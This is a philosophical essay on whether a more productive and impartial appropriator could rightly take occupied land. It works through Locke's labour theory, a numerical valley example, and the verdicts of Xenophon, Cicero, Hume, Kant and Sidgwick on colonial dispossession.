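# Would Better Use Justify Taking Land? The Impartial and More Productive Appropriator as a Thought Experiment

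## Locke's better-use argument and the idealized case

According to the better-use argument, whoever would use a resource more productively thereby gains a right to take it. Colonizers have often made this claim about land. Their critics usually reply that the colonizers had the facts wrong or were judging in their own favour. These are good replies to actual colonizers, but they do not refute the claim itself. Suppose a group of newcomers really would grow far more on a piece of land than the people who live there, and that they weigh everyone's interests fairly before they decide. May they take the land if the occupants refuse to leave?

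Philosophers of property mostly start with how anyone comes to own what nobody held before. Dispossession, or taking land from people who hold it and do not consent, is a harder case. The English philosopher John Locke did most to tie ownership to productive use, in the fifth chapter of his *Second Treatise* (1689), a book mainly about government by consent. Historians still argue over whether he conflated the question of first ownership with that of dispossession.

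### From acorns to acres

Locke starts from the premise that God gave the earth to mankind in common. This makes private property hard to explain, since nobody seems entitled to fence off part of what everyone owns without everyone's consent. Locke answers that each person owns himself and therefore his labour, so when he removes something from its natural state, he joins his labour to it and makes it his. Someone who gathers acorns under an oak owns them as soon as he gathers them. If he had needed all mankind's permission first, he would have starved despite the plenty around him. Likewise, a man owns as much land as he tills, plants, improves and can use the product of.

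The idea of mixing labour with things is the weak spot here. The American philosopher Robert Nozick asked why someone who pours his tomato juice into the sea should gain the sea rather than lose his juice. But the better-use argument may not depend much on mixing. Meisels (2005), in *The Ethical Significance of National Settlement*, reports Jeremy Waldron's point that even if the talk of mixing is incoherent, the claim that labour creates most of the value of things can stand alone. Colonizers and their defenders relied on that claim about value.

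One of Locke's two limits on what people can acquire through labour is spoilage. A man may take as much as he can use before it goes bad, and anything beyond that belongs to others. The limit covers land too. If the grass rots inside a man's fence, or his fruit perishes ungathered, the ground counts as waste despite the fence and somebody else may have it. This is the waste doctrine, the view that someone who will work land may claim it if it lies unused or spoiling. Locke repeats hearsay that in Spain a man may plough neglected land to which he has no title, and that the neighbours thank him for the extra corn, though he adds that he lays no stress on the story. Money later loosens the limit, because a farmer can exchange crops he cannot eat for gold, which does not rot.

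The other limit is that the taker leaves "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who drinks from a river robs nobody, since the whole river is still there. Philosophers call this limit the Lockean proviso, and they often use a weaker form, which requires only that the taker leave others no worse off (roughly Nozick's reading). It is disputable whether Locke meant the proviso as a condition. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke's Political Philosophy*, Waldron thinks that Locke was only describing the plenty of early times, because a strict condition would oblige everyone to starve as soon as land ran short. Gopal Sreenivasan replies that Locke repeats the phrase too often for it to have no role in his argument. The proviso also explains, as nothing else in the chapter does, how others can be thought to consent to a taking, since the taking does not harm them.

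Then come the numbers. Locke estimates that an acre of enclosed and cultivated land yields ten times as much as an equally rich acre lying in common. It follows, he says, that a man who encloses ten acres and lives from them as well as he could have lived from a hundred has in effect given ninety acres to mankind. He at once calls this estimate low and puts the true ratio nearer a hundred to one, asking whether a thousand acres of American woods would supply their inhabitants as well as ten acres of Devonshire. A few pages on he compares an English acre bearing twenty bushels of wheat, worth £5 a year, with an American acre of the same natural quality, whose yearly profit to an Indian might not be worth a penny. He settles on less than a thousandth. (£5 was 1,200 pence, so the arithmetic is fair enough.)

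However, Locke changes the unit of comparison. His ratios of ten and a hundred compare provisions, the things people eat and use, while his ratio of a thousand compares prices, with the Indian's profit valued at what it would sell for in England. A low price for venison in Devonshire does not make a family that lives on it any poorer.

In the chapter's most quoted comparison, Locke writes that a king of a large and fruitful territory in America eats, lodges and dresses worse than a day labourer in England. The labourer presumably has little or no land, so if he still lives better than the king, perhaps a productive economy gives the landless something worth more than land. C. B. Macpherson, whose interpretation the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, thinks the proviso can still be met in this way once all the land has been taken, because people who can no longer get land can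 more easily get what they need to live. Sreenivasan objects that someone who can only work for others at subsistence wages has lost the freedom to keep the full surplus he creates. Macpherson is considering the labourer's standard of living and Sreenivasan his dependence on an employer, and much of the later debate about better use divides along the same line.

### Used, or used better

Locke's text does not permit taking land from people who already farm it on the ground that somebody else would farm it better. In section 34 he writes that God gave the world to the industrious and rational, which may sound as if the best farmer should have the land, but the next sentence tells against that reading. Whoever has as good land left for his own improvement "ought not to meddle with what was already improved by another's Labour", since he would then be after the benefit of another man's pains.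 In section 45 the land still open for claiming is land that the people who dwell on it neither do nor can use. Both passages treat use as a threshold, and Locke nowhere asks whether a stranger could get twice the crop from land already in use.

Section 35 supports the same conclusion but gets less attention. Locke holds that in a country with people, money and a government, such as England, nobody may enclose any part of a common without the consent of the other commoners. By his own ratios, enclosure would multiply the harvest, but he still forbids it because the commoners hold the land jointly under the law, and because what remained would not be as good for them as the whole had been.

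Some readers disagree. Quiggin, in *Locke's theory of just expropriation*, argues that the chapter is a theory of how to take land from people who are already living off it. On his reading, Locke's central claim is that uncultivated land is nearly worthless and so rightfully belongs to those who improve it. Michael Green goes further and holds that, by Locke's principles, hunting and gathering broke the law of nature once agriculture existed, because it tied up resources that others could have drawn more from. These readings have a point, because although Locke's rule is a threshold, he defends it by comparing yields, and that reasoning does not obviously stop at the threshold. If a ten-to-one yield favours tilled land over wild land, a higher yield would seem to favour land tilled well over land tilled badly. The better-use argument is this reasoning without the threshold.

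A defender of the threshold can answer that yield explains why God would want anyone to enclose land, while labour explains who gets which piece. The first farmer's work is already in the ground, so a better farmer who takes the field takes that work too. Whether this answer succeeds depends on whether title rests on the labour spent or on the increase it brings. Locke never had to choose, because he thought the two went together in his cases. Anglo-American property law does not quite settle the question either. Claeys (2012), in *Locke Unlocked*, discusses both adverse possession, which eventually gives title to a squatter who occupies and uses land, and trespass, which lets an idle owner keep out a stranger who would use the land gainfully. Neither doctrine transfers a working farm to someone who would farm it better.

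In the 1630s, before Locke wrote, John Winthrop, the first governor of the Massachusetts Bay Colony, argued that common land nobody had subdued was free to anyone who would improve it, and that settlers who left Native people enough for their use could lawfully take the rest (Squadrito 1996, *Locke and the Dispossession of the American Indian*). The premise that this land was unworked was often false. By the seventeenth century, farming had overtaken hunting as the main source of food in southern New England. Even in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, near the northern limit of maize, McLeester, Ferwerda and colleagues (2025) found densely packed raised fields built by ancestral Menominee communities (*Archaeological evidence of intensive indigenous farming in Michigan's Upper Peninsula, USA*).

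Scholars disagree about how far Locke is responsible for this. Murray (2022), in *John Locke’s Theory of Property, and the Dispossession of Indigenous Peoples*, holds that his theory gave settlers a compelling justification. The best evidence is Locke's threshold for owning land. He counts land without pasturage, tillage or planting as waste, so a hunter owns the deer he kills but not the ground he hunts over, however long his people have depended on it. Squadrito answers that policy-makers did not in fact cite Locke's argument, and that Locke denied conquerors any right to the possessions of the conquered. One of the temporary laws for Carolina that he helped to draft would have required settlers to leave the land near native settlements unplanted, for the natives' use. She also points out that Locke never explains how anyone is to appropriate waste land when the people living on it resist,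 which is the gap the thought experiment starts from.

### Granting the facts

Philosophers who grant the colonizer's factual claims do so for the same reason an experimenter holds other variables fixed. Real dispossession involved false surveys, self-serving judges, broken treaties and killing, any of which would be enough to condemn it, so the historical cases cannot show whether the better-use argument is itself sound. If taking the land would still be wrong without the lies and bias, the principle is at fault, and an honest colonizer with accurate figures would also have done wrong. If it would be permissible, then colonization was wrong because of the lies, bias and violence, and a better-informed colonizer could have a case for taking land, which many people will find alarming.

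Quiggin, a modern writer, takes the second view without favoring empire. He compares Locke's reasoning with *Kelo v. City of New London* (2005), in which the US Supreme Court let a city force homeowners to sell so that developers could put the land to more profitable use. He thinks the principle is correct if the facts the Court assumed are true, because governments create property rights and may reallocate them when society benefits. But he disputes those facts, since monetary benefits tend to crowd out the real but hard-to-measure value of people's attachment to their homes. This objection would not apply if the assumed facts were true.

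The thought experiment therefore concerns an idealized appropriator who, by stipulation, is actually more productive and judges this impartially. "More productive" and "impartial" need exact definitions, or the stipulation will already contain an answer.

*More productive* means that the newcomers would get more from the same land by a measure the occupants also accept. Locke's penny valuation fails this test because the occupants never agreed to value their hunting in English prices. A count of harvested grain passes if both peoples eat grain. But the occupants can accept that measure, agree that the newcomers would grow more, and still deny that this is any reason to leave.

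*Impartial* means that the newcomers give equal weight to everyone's interests, so a loss to an occupant counts as much as the same loss to a newcomer. They also make no factual errors about yields, how the occupants use the land, or what would happen to the occupants afterwards. Finally, they would reach the same verdict if the roles were reversed. This last requirement excludes a colonizer who accepts the better-use argument only while he is the better user, but not one who would give up his own land to more skilful farmers. Because an impartial judge can still hold a mistaken theory, stipulating impartiality does not settle whether better use justifies taking land.

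Locke gives a further reason to distinguish fairness from entitlement. He says that the state of nature, or life without a common government, lacks, among other things, "a known and indifferent Judge, with Authority" to settle disputes. By "indifferent" he means unbiased, and he thinks people are too partial to themselves to judge their own cases well. The idealized appropriator is impartial, but nobody has given him authority. One question the thought experiment isolates is whether a judge who is certain to be right still needs authority. Actual history could not isolate that question because no such judge existed.

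### The valley example

A numerical example makes the disagreements easier to see. A thousand people occupy a valley, and each grows 100 measures of grain a year. Four thousand newcomers arrive who already have 80 measures each from land elsewhere, which they will keep whatever happens. In the valley they could grow 1,000,000 measures a year to the occupants' 100,000, a ratio of ten to one, the lowest Locke gives. Both peoples agree on the figures, the newcomers are impartial in the sense just given, and the occupants refuse to leave. Because the occupants farm the land, they are clearly above Locke's threshold, so his waste doctrine gives the newcomers no claim.

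The example has three variants. In unpaid expulsion, the newcomers drive the occupants out and keep the whole harvest of a million measures, a gain of 250 each, while the occupants get only 20 each from land elsewhere. In paid expulsion, the newcomers again take everything but pay each occupant 200 a year, which leaves the newcomers a gain of 200 each. The occupants stop farming and live on the payment. In sharing, the newcomers farm half the valley, harvest 500,000 measures and pay each occupant 150, which leaves the newcomers a gain of 87.5 each. The occupants stay, and each still grows 50 on the other half.

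| Measures of grain a year | Each occupant has | Each newcomer has | Total grain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupants keep the valley | 100 | 80 | 420,000 |
| Unpaid expulsion | 20 | 330 | 1,340,000 |
| Paid expulsion | 200 | 280 | 1,320,000 |
| Sharing | 200 | 167.5 | 870,000 |

Unpaid expulsion yields a slightly higher total than paid expulsion only because the unpaid occupants still have to farm somewhere. Paid expulsion and sharing both leave the occupants with the same 200 measures, so the only difference to them is whether they may stay. If they stay, each newcomer gets 112.5 fewer measures a year. Anyone who thinks sharing is permissible and paid expulsion is wrong must think that something other than grain is worth that much, or that it is not the kind of thing to weigh against grain at all.

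The two conditions establish who would farm better and who judges fairly, but they leave much open, including what payment the winner owes the loser and how needy the newcomers are. The newcomers start somewhat poorer than the occupants, but they have an income, and nothing in the example suggests they are starving. If they were, they might have a different kind of claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most scholars find in Locke a duty of charity towards people with no other means of subsistence. Such a claim does not depend on better use, so starving people who farmed badly would have it too.

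Paid expulsion also raises a question about consent. The occupants' grain doubles but they still refuse to leave, and one has to decide whether their refusal is still binding when so many others lose so much by it. The Spanish theologian Francisco de Vitoria thought in 1532 that it was, at least for the natives of America. By Squadrito's account, he held that they were the true owners of their land and that others could acquire it only by purchase or with their express consent. The example doesn't specify whether the occupants would also refuse to divide the valley with others, and people with different theories will want to fill in that detail differently.

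Finally, the amount of grain people have is not the same as their welfare. Gaining 200 measures may help someone who already has 80 less than losing 80 hurts someone who had 100, and some of the land's value to people has nothing to do with grain. Murray describes Native American peoples who believed that the land owned its inhabitants, a belief the table does not account for. Squadrito quotes Satanta, a Kiowa chief, who said that his people grew pale and died on a reservation. An impartial newcomer has to count these interests because he gives everyone's interests equal weight. If he does, the better farmer may not be making the better use of the land.

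Locke gives several kinds of reasons for his view. He thinks the law of nature commands preserving as much of mankind as possible, which invites counting lives. On A. John Simmons's interpretation, he hints that nobody may treat his equals as mere means. He also makes consent the source of legitimate government. Later philosophers developed these ideas into three separate families of theory. Consequentialists hold that the right act or rule is the one with the best overall results. Utilitarians, including Henry Sidgwick, who applied the view to colonization, are consequentialists who measure those results in welfare. Rights theorists like Nozick hold that a right is a side constraint, a limit on what anyone may do in pursuit of any goal, rather than one more good to maximize. Contractualists hold that principles are right when the people they bind could agree to them, or could not reasonably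 reject them.

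## Verdicts before 1800: Xenophon, Cicero, Hume and Kant

Philosophers answered the better-use argument long before anyone sorted them into consequentialists, rights theorists and contractualists. One of the oldest answers is a story in Xenophon's *Cyropaedia*, a partly fictional life of Cyrus the Great from around 370 BC. The young Cyrus tells his mother that he needs no further lessons in justice, because his teacher used to let him judge the other boys' disputes and he had gone wrong only once. In that case, a big boy with a little tunic had pulled a big tunic off a little boy and dressed him in the little one. Cyrus decided that it was better for both of them if each kept the tunic that fitted, and the teacher flogged him for it.

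Cyrus had nothing to gain from either boy, and the teacher does not dispute what he said about the sizes. The teacher says Cyrus would have been right if his job had been to judge the fit. But his job was to decide whose tunic it was, so he should have asked whether it belonged to the boy who took it by force or to the boy who had bought it or had it made. The closest match in the valley example is paid expulsion, because the little boy ends up better off by the judge's measure but nobody asked him.

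The teacher's stated reason is that what is lawful is right and what is unlawful is wrong, so a judge must side with the law. If he means only that justice is whatever the law happens to be, he has no answer for the valley, because the newcomers and the occupants share no law. Danzig (2009), in *Big Boys and Little Boys*, thinks this reading is mistaken. On Danzig's reading, the teacher is explaining that the law is just because of a ban on violence that binds everyone before there are any laws. The Greek gives this some support, since the word translated as "wrong" is *biaion*, which means violent or forcible. Such a ban would hold between two peoples who had never met, and it would condemn even sharing if the newcomers imposed it by force.

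Xenophon's own view is harder to pin down. In his *Memorabilia*, Socrates also thinks that the law is just, but because obeying it benefits the community. Danzig points out that this reason supports both sides of the tunic case, since the community gains when judges stick to the law and sometimes also when a judge breaks it to give people what suits them. So it cannot support a ban on violence in every case. Danzig adds that the grown Cyrus, once he has the power to coerce, hands out goods by merit, on the same principle he applied to the tunics, and avoids violence where he can, but only out of prudence. The flogging apparently did not convince him. His mother had warned him not to come home from his grandfather's court in Media with the principles of a tyrant, one of which is that one man should have more than everybody else.

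### The wise man's bread

The Roman statesman Cicero was more willing to let the better user have the thing, within limits. In the third book of *On Duties* (44 BC), he says that profiting from another person's loss is more contrary to nature than death or poverty. He compares society to a body that would die if each limb drew off its neighbour's strength. He then asks whether a wise man who is starving may take food from a man who is no use to anybody. Cicero answers that taking it only to save himself would be wrong, however worthless the other man may be, but that nobody should blame him if by staying alive he could do great service to his country and to human society. He reasons that the law of nature protects the common interest, which suffers badly when a wise, good and brave man dies, so it permits such a man to take what he needs to live from someone idle. Cicero adds that the wise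 man must beware of letting self-love supply him with a pretext.

This is nearly the better-use argument, applied to bread. The food goes to the man who will do more good with it, and the danger Cicero sees is bias, which an idealized appropriator does not have. But Cicero's permission does not cover the newcomers to the valley, because his wise man is starving and the man with the food is idle, while the newcomers have an income and the occupants work for their living. To limit the permission to emergencies, though, Cicero would need to explain why the common interest lets a starving man take a loaf but does not let four thousand people take a valley that could feed ten times as many as it does now. His comparison with the body gives only part of an answer. It explains why a society cannot survive if everyone takes from everyone, which is a reason against a general licence but not against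 a rare and well-judged exception.

Later in the same book Cicero reports some cases from the Stoic philosopher Hecaton of Rhodes. Hecaton says that if a fool is holding a plank from a sinking ship, it would be unjust for a wise man to pull it away from him. The shipowner may not take it either, since the ship belongs to the passengers until the voyage ends. But if two wise men reach for one plank, the one whose life is worth less to himself or to his country should give way, and if they are equal they should settle it as if by lot. So Hecaton compares the value of lives only where the loser accepts the comparison and lets go, not where someone would have to use force. It is unclear how this fits with the bread case. Perhaps Cicero assumes that a man who loses a loaf will merely go hungry, or perhaps he reports Hecaton without fully agreeing.

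### Hume's perfect ruler

David Hume knew the story of the tunics and sided with the teacher, though his reason is closer to the one Danzig finds in Socrates. In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume argues that justice exists only because it is useful to the public. He defends this by imagining changes to the human condition, one at a time, and asking whether rules of property would still be useful. There would be no point in dividing up goods if nature supplied everything in abundance, or in marking boundaries if everyone cared as much for others as for himself. After a shipwreck, Hume lets people seize whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before, which makes him more lenient than Hecaton. Rules of property are useful between these extremes, where goods are scarce but work can increase them, and where people favour themselves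 but can learn to restrain themselves.

Hume then imagines a rational creature who knows nothing about human nature and has to choose rules of property for mankind. Its first thought would be to give the largest possessions to the people with the most extensive virtue, so that everyone's power to do good matched his wish to do it. In a world governed by an infinitely intelligent being who decided each case separately, Hume says, this rule "would certainly have place". But he thinks human beings could not apply it, because merit is hard to see and everyone overrates his own. The rule would settle nothing, and society would fall apart. During the English civil wars some religious enthusiasts believed that only saints should inherit the earth, and Hume approves of the magistrates who treated such people as common robbers.

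An appendix to the *Enquiry* applies this to Cyrus. Hume says that Cyrus was young and inexperienced and looked only at the case in front of him, while his teacher had in view the general, inflexible rules that keep the peace in society. A single act of justice may do harm by itself, as when the law takes an estate from a generous man who acquired it by mistake and gives it to a miser who is already rich. The good comes from the whole system, which Hume compares to a vault, where each stone would fall if the others did not hold it up. So he thinks the little boy's claim to his tunic rests entirely on the usefulness of a rule that lets people keep their clothes.

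Hume had already admitted, in his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), that such rules often leave things with people whom they do not suit. His remedy was transfer by consent. Owners may sell or give away what someone else could use better, so goods can move to better users without a judge deciding who should have them. For most purposes this is a good answer to the better-use argument, since newcomers who can grow ten times as much can afford to offer the occupants a high price. The remedy fails in the valley example because the occupants refuse to leave even if they are paid.

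Hume objects that people can't apply the better-use rule reliably, because merit is obscure and they overrate their own. By stipulation, the idealized appropriator can recognize merit and doesn't overrate its own. If the newcomers judge the valley as an infinitely intelligent ruler would, Hume seems to have no objection left. His ruler rewards virtue rather than skill at farming, but does so to put resources where they will do most good, and the newcomers are impartial as well as skilful. Hume would probably still want them to compensate the occupants since, as he observes, inequality takes more satisfaction from the poor than it adds to the rich. That counts against leaving the occupants with 20 measures each while the newcomers have 330.

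A Humean can try to argue against the expulsion. Hume thinks that whatever a man produces or improves by his own industry should be his for ever, because this encourages people to be industrious. Farmers in the next valley who hear about the expulsion may stop draining their fields. The rules also have to be ones that ordinary people can apply. The newcomers are impartial, but the occupants have only their word for it. If people may take land whenever they are impartial, many will falsely claim to be.

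These points may be enough to defeat the newcomers' claim in any world much like ours. But they concern side effects and verification, which one can stipulate away too. Suppose everyone knows that the newcomers are impartial, and that they have counted the effect of discouraging farmers and still found the gain much larger than the loss. Then it is hard to see how Hume could defend the occupants.

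### Creatures too weak to resist

In another passage in the same section, Hume leaves the occupants even worse off. He imagines a rational species living among us that is so much weaker in body and mind that it could never resist us or make us feel its resentment. He thinks humanity would oblige us to treat these creatures gently, but we would be under no restraint of justice towards them. They would hold their possessions only by our permission and would have to give up at once whatever we wanted. Ignoring the rules of justice would cause the strong no inconvenience, so he concludes that the rules would be useless and would never arise.

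Hume says that this is plainly our situation with regard to animals, and that the superiority of Europeans over "barbarous Indians" tempted Europeans to imagine themselves on the same footing with regard to them, and to throw off all restraints of justice and even of humanity. The words "tempted" and "imagine" suggest that the Europeans were mistaken. Native Americans could resist and resent, so Europeans owed them justice, and by Hume's account Europeans did not even give them the gentle usage they would have owed to helpless creatures. But Hume's complaint rests on a mistake of fact by the Europeans. If the Native Americans had really been as weak as the colonizers supposed, he could still have condemned the cruelty, but he could not have said that anyone stole their land.

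Locke's threshold for holding land was use, while Hume's is the power to make trouble for anyone who takes it. The two are separate, since a people may farm well and fight badly. If the occupants of the valley could make the newcomers regret taking it, then on Hume's view the two peoples owe each other justice, even though the newcomers are better farmers. If the occupants could not, they hold the valley only by the newcomers' permission, and this would be true even if the newcomers were not better farmers.

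Rules that restrained the strong would be very useful to the weak, so Hume can call them useless only by counting the convenience of the strong alone. Yet he derives justice from its usefulness to the public, and he does not explain why the public excludes rational creatures who live among us and can suffer from our greed. An impartial newcomer would have to count them, so unlike Hume's "arbitrary lords", he would have a reason to bind himself by rules. This helps the occupants less than it may seem, since he could still find, after counting everyone, that the best rule lets him have the valley.

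Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, reads the passage more kindly. She notes that the *Treatise* names two conditions for justice, moderate scarcity and moderate selfishness, and that the *Enquiry* adds a third, a rough equality in people's power to make their resentment felt. On the most charitable reading, she thinks, Hume means that the weak cannot depend on the conventions of the strong to protect them, not that those conventions never could. Children, for example, make no laws but can have rights under them. She also thinks Hume has women mainly in mind. He goes on to say that men in many nations have reduced women to a similar slavery, though women are commonly able to break up the men's confederacy and share in the men's rights.

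On Baier's reading, Hume's passage would be a warning rather than a licence. That fits Hume's habit of explaining how conventions arise, but fits less well with his statement that we "should not, properly speaking, lie under any restraint of justice" towards such creatures. Later philosophers who base morality on mutual advantage, above all David Gauthier, have had to deal with the harsher reading.

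### Kant on other people's land

The German philosopher Immanuel Kant rejected taking land for better use, and his argument does not depend on anyone being biased. In *The Philosophy of Law*, the 1887 English version of his *Doctrine of Right* (1797), he first argues that a person cannot have a relation of right to a thing. A right in a thing is a right against other people who might use it, so a man alone on the earth could own nothing. Working the soil therefore cannot make it someone's property. In section 15, Kant says that a person need not build on land, till it or drain it to acquire it. Working land is only an outward sign that somebody has taken possession, and other signs take less effort.

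For Kant, the first comer acquires land by taking control of it before anyone else does. But his will alone cannot put others under an obligation they would not otherwise have. That obligation has to come from a united will of all, which takes definite form only in a state with common laws. Until such a state exists, others must respect his ownership, but it is only provisional.

Kant next considers whether hunters may resist a neighbouring people of shepherds who want to impose their own way of using the soil, or shepherds resist farmers. He answers that they certainly may, since a people that keeps within its own boundaries may live on its land as it likes. He then puts the colonizer's case about as well as a colonizer could. He asks whether, if we come near a people with whom we have no prospect of a civil union, such as the American Indians or the inhabitants of New Holland (now Australia),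 we may found a colony by force to bring them under law, or get their land by a deceptive purchase. Otherwise, the argument goes, great regions that are now splendidly populated might have stayed empty of civilized people for ever, and nature seems to abhor such a vacuum. Kant calls this a "flimsy veil of injustice" that amounts to letting a good end justify any means, and he rejects this way of acquiring land.

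Section 62 of Kant's *Doctrine of Right* allows people to settle in a newly discovered country if they stay far enough from the existing inhabitants that neither people restricts the other's use of its land. Where the inhabitants are herders or hunters who need wide open tracts, settlers may come only by contract, and the contract must not exploit the inhabitants' ignorance about giving up land. Kant therefore protects the hunter's land, whereas Locke gave the hunter only the deer he killed. Kant also answers the objection that the whole earth would still be lawless if everyone had been so scrupulous about force. He compares it with the revolutionary's excuse for violently overthrowing a bad constitution, since both would permit injustice once and for all so that justice can flourish afterwards.

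In *On Perpetual Peace* (1795), Kant gives strangers only a right to visit. He grants that all human beings share possession of the earth's surface and that nobody originally had more right than anyone else to a particular place. Because the earth is a globe, people cannot scatter for ever and have to put up with one another. A stranger may therefore arrive and offer to deal with the inhabitants, and they may turn him away as long as this does not cause his death. The trading states of Europe, he says, treated visiting as equivalent to conquest, and regarded America and the Spice Islands as belonging to no one because they counted the inhabitants as nothing. Kant thinks China and Japan were wise to restrict such guests.

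The occupants of the valley may therefore turn the newcomers away, since the newcomers have 80 measures each elsewhere and will not die. If the newcomers were starving, the occupants could not send them off to die, but would only have to give them refuge, not a farm. Kant would forbid both kinds of expulsion, and also sharing, unless the occupants agreed to share in a contract they understood.

Making the newcomers impartial and more productive does not change Kant's verdict. Their productivity is irrelevant because yield plays no part in his account of title. He does not dispute that the colonies are now splendidly populated, but he condemns the way the colonizers got them. Impartiality makes no difference either, though the reason is less obvious. An impartial verdict is still one party's verdict, and Kant's point about the single will does not depend on whether that will is selfish. Locke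 complained that the state of nature lacks an indifferent judge with authority. The newcomers are indifferent but have no authority, and Kant holds that a judge needs it even when he is right about the merits.

Kant denies only that the newcomers may rearrange the land by themselves. The occupants' title is provisional, and he says it will remain so until the original contract includes the whole human race. Presumably a common legislature in which the occupants took part could change the boundaries.

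But Kant also says in section 15 that everyone may use force to bring others out of the state of nature and into a state with common laws. The newcomers could use that permission to force the occupants into a common state, hold a vote on who should farm the valley, and win it by four to one. Part of the reply is that Kant's colonial case has a condition, that neither nature nor chance has made us neighbours of this people, but only our own will. People have to live under common laws if they cannot avoid each other, but the newcomers have land elsewhere and could have avoided the conflict by staying at home. Kant also denies, in *On Perpetual Peace*, that outsiders may force a state that already has its own laws into a wider union. The reply is weaker if a flood has driven the newcomers into a valley whose people have no state.

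Another awkward remark of Kant's is that a first taker's claim reaches only as far as he can defend it, since he cannot command land he cannot protect. Though this may resemble Hume's threshold, Kant is fixing how much empty land or sea a claimant can take in, and he uses the range of a cannon to decide how far a coast extends. He does not say that a people loses its fields when a stronger people arrives, and the discussion of colonies that follows would make little sense if he thought so.

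### Kant's earlier defence of colonies

Kleingeld (2014) argues in *Kant's Second Thoughts on Colonialism* that Kant defended European colonialism until the early 1790s. In lectures that probably date from 1782, he told his students that India would be happier under a European sovereign. In 1784 he wrote that Europe would probably someday give laws to the other parts of the world, and in 1788 he published a ranking of the human races with Native Americans at the bottom. As late as 1792 he lectured on the Caribbean sugar islands as an investor might, and called the number of slaves the proper standard of wealth there. Three years later, in *On Perpetual Peace*, he described the same islands as a place of the cruellest slavery and was glad that they made no real profit.

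Some scholars see less of a break. According to Kleingeld, Thomas McCarthy thinks Kant was ambivalent, condemning colonialism on grounds of morality and right while regarding it as necessary for spreading civilization and right across the world. Kleingeld replies that she finds no criticism of colonialism in Kant's texts from the 1780s and no defence of it in those from the mid and late 1790s, as one would expect if he had changed his mind.

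Robert Bernasconi doubts that Kant ever gave up his racism, and points out that Kant republished his essays on race in the late 1790s. Kleingeld answers that republishing an old essay does not mean endorsing all of it, and that Kant left the ranking of races, which he had taught for years, out of his *Anthropology* (1798). Williams (2014), in *Colonialism in Kant's Political Philosophy*, finds strong evidence that Kant disliked European expansion, but notes that Kant is still harsh in the *Anthropology* about some peoples, including those of European Turkey. The dates favour Kleingeld on the narrower question of whether Kant stopped defending colonies.

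If McCarthy is right, Kant was ambivalent about history, but that doesn't make him ambivalent about permission, since someone can think a wrong had good results without thinking anybody was permitted to commit it. Kant makes a similar distinction in *On Perpetual Peace*, where he claims that nature has used war to spread people over the earth and then explains that what nature wills in this sense is nobody's duty.

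Kant's earlier position is worse for the occupants. By 1785 he had published the principle that nobody may use human beings merely as means, but Kleingeld argues that his racial hierarchy let him exempt non-Europeans from it because he thought they could not govern themselves. His later refusal is firm because he had come to believe that all peoples could. It protects only peoples he considers capable of self-government, much as Hume's restraint of justice protects only those with the power to resist.

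### Execution and principle

Hume objects to how the better-use rule would be applied, while Kant objects to the rule itself. Both could condemn actual colonizers, so the difference appears only as those applying the rule become better judges. Hume's case for the occupants weakens as the newcomers get better at telling who would use the valley well and everyone becomes surer of their judgment, even though the occupants have done nothing differently. Many people will find it odd for a right to depend on how well the newcomers judge. Kant's case stays as strong as it was. But under his rule the two peoples together have 900,000 fewer measures of grain a year than they would have under paid expulsion, and he would give the same answer if the figure were nine million.

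The older cases also divide into objections about execution and objections of principle. Cicero's warning about self-love concerns execution, so a sufficiently honest taker could answer it. Hecaton objects on principle when he refuses to let the wise man take the plank from the fool by force, and so does the Persian teacher if Danzig is right about the ban on violence. Anyone who would excuse an unbiased and well-informed colonizer agrees with Hume, and their verdict depends on evidence about the results. A reader who still objects needs a reason unrelated to the judge's faults, and has to explain why no harvest, however large, could outweigh it.

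## The utilitarian answer from Bentham and Sidgwick onward

Like Hume, utilitarians judge the matter by results, and the Cambridge philosopher Henry Sidgwick applied this view to colonies in *The Elements of Politics* (1891). His ultimate end is the total happiness of everyone concerned, natives and settlers alike. He argues that an individual or a group may have exclusive use of a piece of land because nobody could otherwise get its full advantages as an instrument of production. This is close to Locke's claim about value, without the mixing of labour. If ownership exists for the sake of production, it presumably gives way where it holds production back, and Sidgwick draws that conclusion in chapter 15. He thinks a greatly under-peopled state has no absolute right to shut out orderly settlers, and that hunters' moral right to their hunting grounds cannot override the claim of "civilised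 races to expand".

In chapter 18, Sidgwick sets conditions on settlement. Settlers should never deprive natives of definite property rights without full compensation, and natives should cede those rights voluntarily as far as possible. Even a people that never claimed to own its land should be compensated for lost hunting and fishing. But Sidgwick cannot hold "that compulsory transfer is in principle inadmissible". He argues that hunters have no absolute right to keep the plough off their land, just as a farmer in a civilised state has no right to stop a railway from crossing his. He would still avoid force wherever possible, even where it seems justifiable in the abstract, because it is likely to provoke violent resentment. Sidgwick thus counts resentment among the bad consequences of force, whereas Hume thought justice applied only to people who could make others feel their resentment.

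This principle would justify taking land in more cases than Locke's waste doctrine, which would have protected the farmer in the railway example. Sidgwick mostly has thinly inhabited regions in mind, and he says that where the conquered already farm their land, making room for settlers can usually be only a minor aim of conquest. But he is describing what usually happens, and his principle would not protect the valley's occupants if the gain from moving them were large enough.

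The railway is also a doubtful analogy for taking the valley. It takes a strip of the farm and leaves the farmer on the rest, so it resembles sharing more than expulsion. The farmer can ride on it, and he lives under the parliament that authorized it, whereas Kant's complaint was that colonizers have no such authority. Sidgwick partly sees this last difficulty, since he wants no serious interference with natives without evidence of their consent, except in special circumstances. But one of his exceptions is interference that settlers need for security in exercising "rights that they may fairly claim". If the claim to expand is one of those rights, the exception permits the interference that the rule was meant to prevent.

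Sidgwick calls the natives savages and an inferior race, and he expects immigration to "modify or submerge" their barbarism. Schultz (2007), in *Mill and Sidgwick, Imperialism and Racism*, argues that Sidgwick and John Stuart Mill could both be called racist on some plausible understandings of the word. Sidgwick's views affect his utilitarian calculation as well as his tone, because someone who thinks a people will gain by being absorbed into a better one will count their losses as small.

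The political theorist David Miller, in *The Political Philosophy of Henry Sidgwick*, thinks Sidgwick let the opinions of his own social circle influence how he applied the principle of utility. For example, Sidgwick counts the pride that cultivated citizens take in ruling others well among the benefits of colonies, and Miller asks whether people could learn to be proud of something else. Miller also questions Sidgwick's view that a state may keep whatever land it controls tolerably well. If effective control gives a state the right to territory, he asks, why not assign each territory to the state that would control it best? This is the better-use argument applied to government. The obvious answer is that people may resist a better ruler because they think he has no right to rule them, which could make him govern worse. A utilitarian who gives this answer lets other people's non-utilitarian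 beliefs decide the case.

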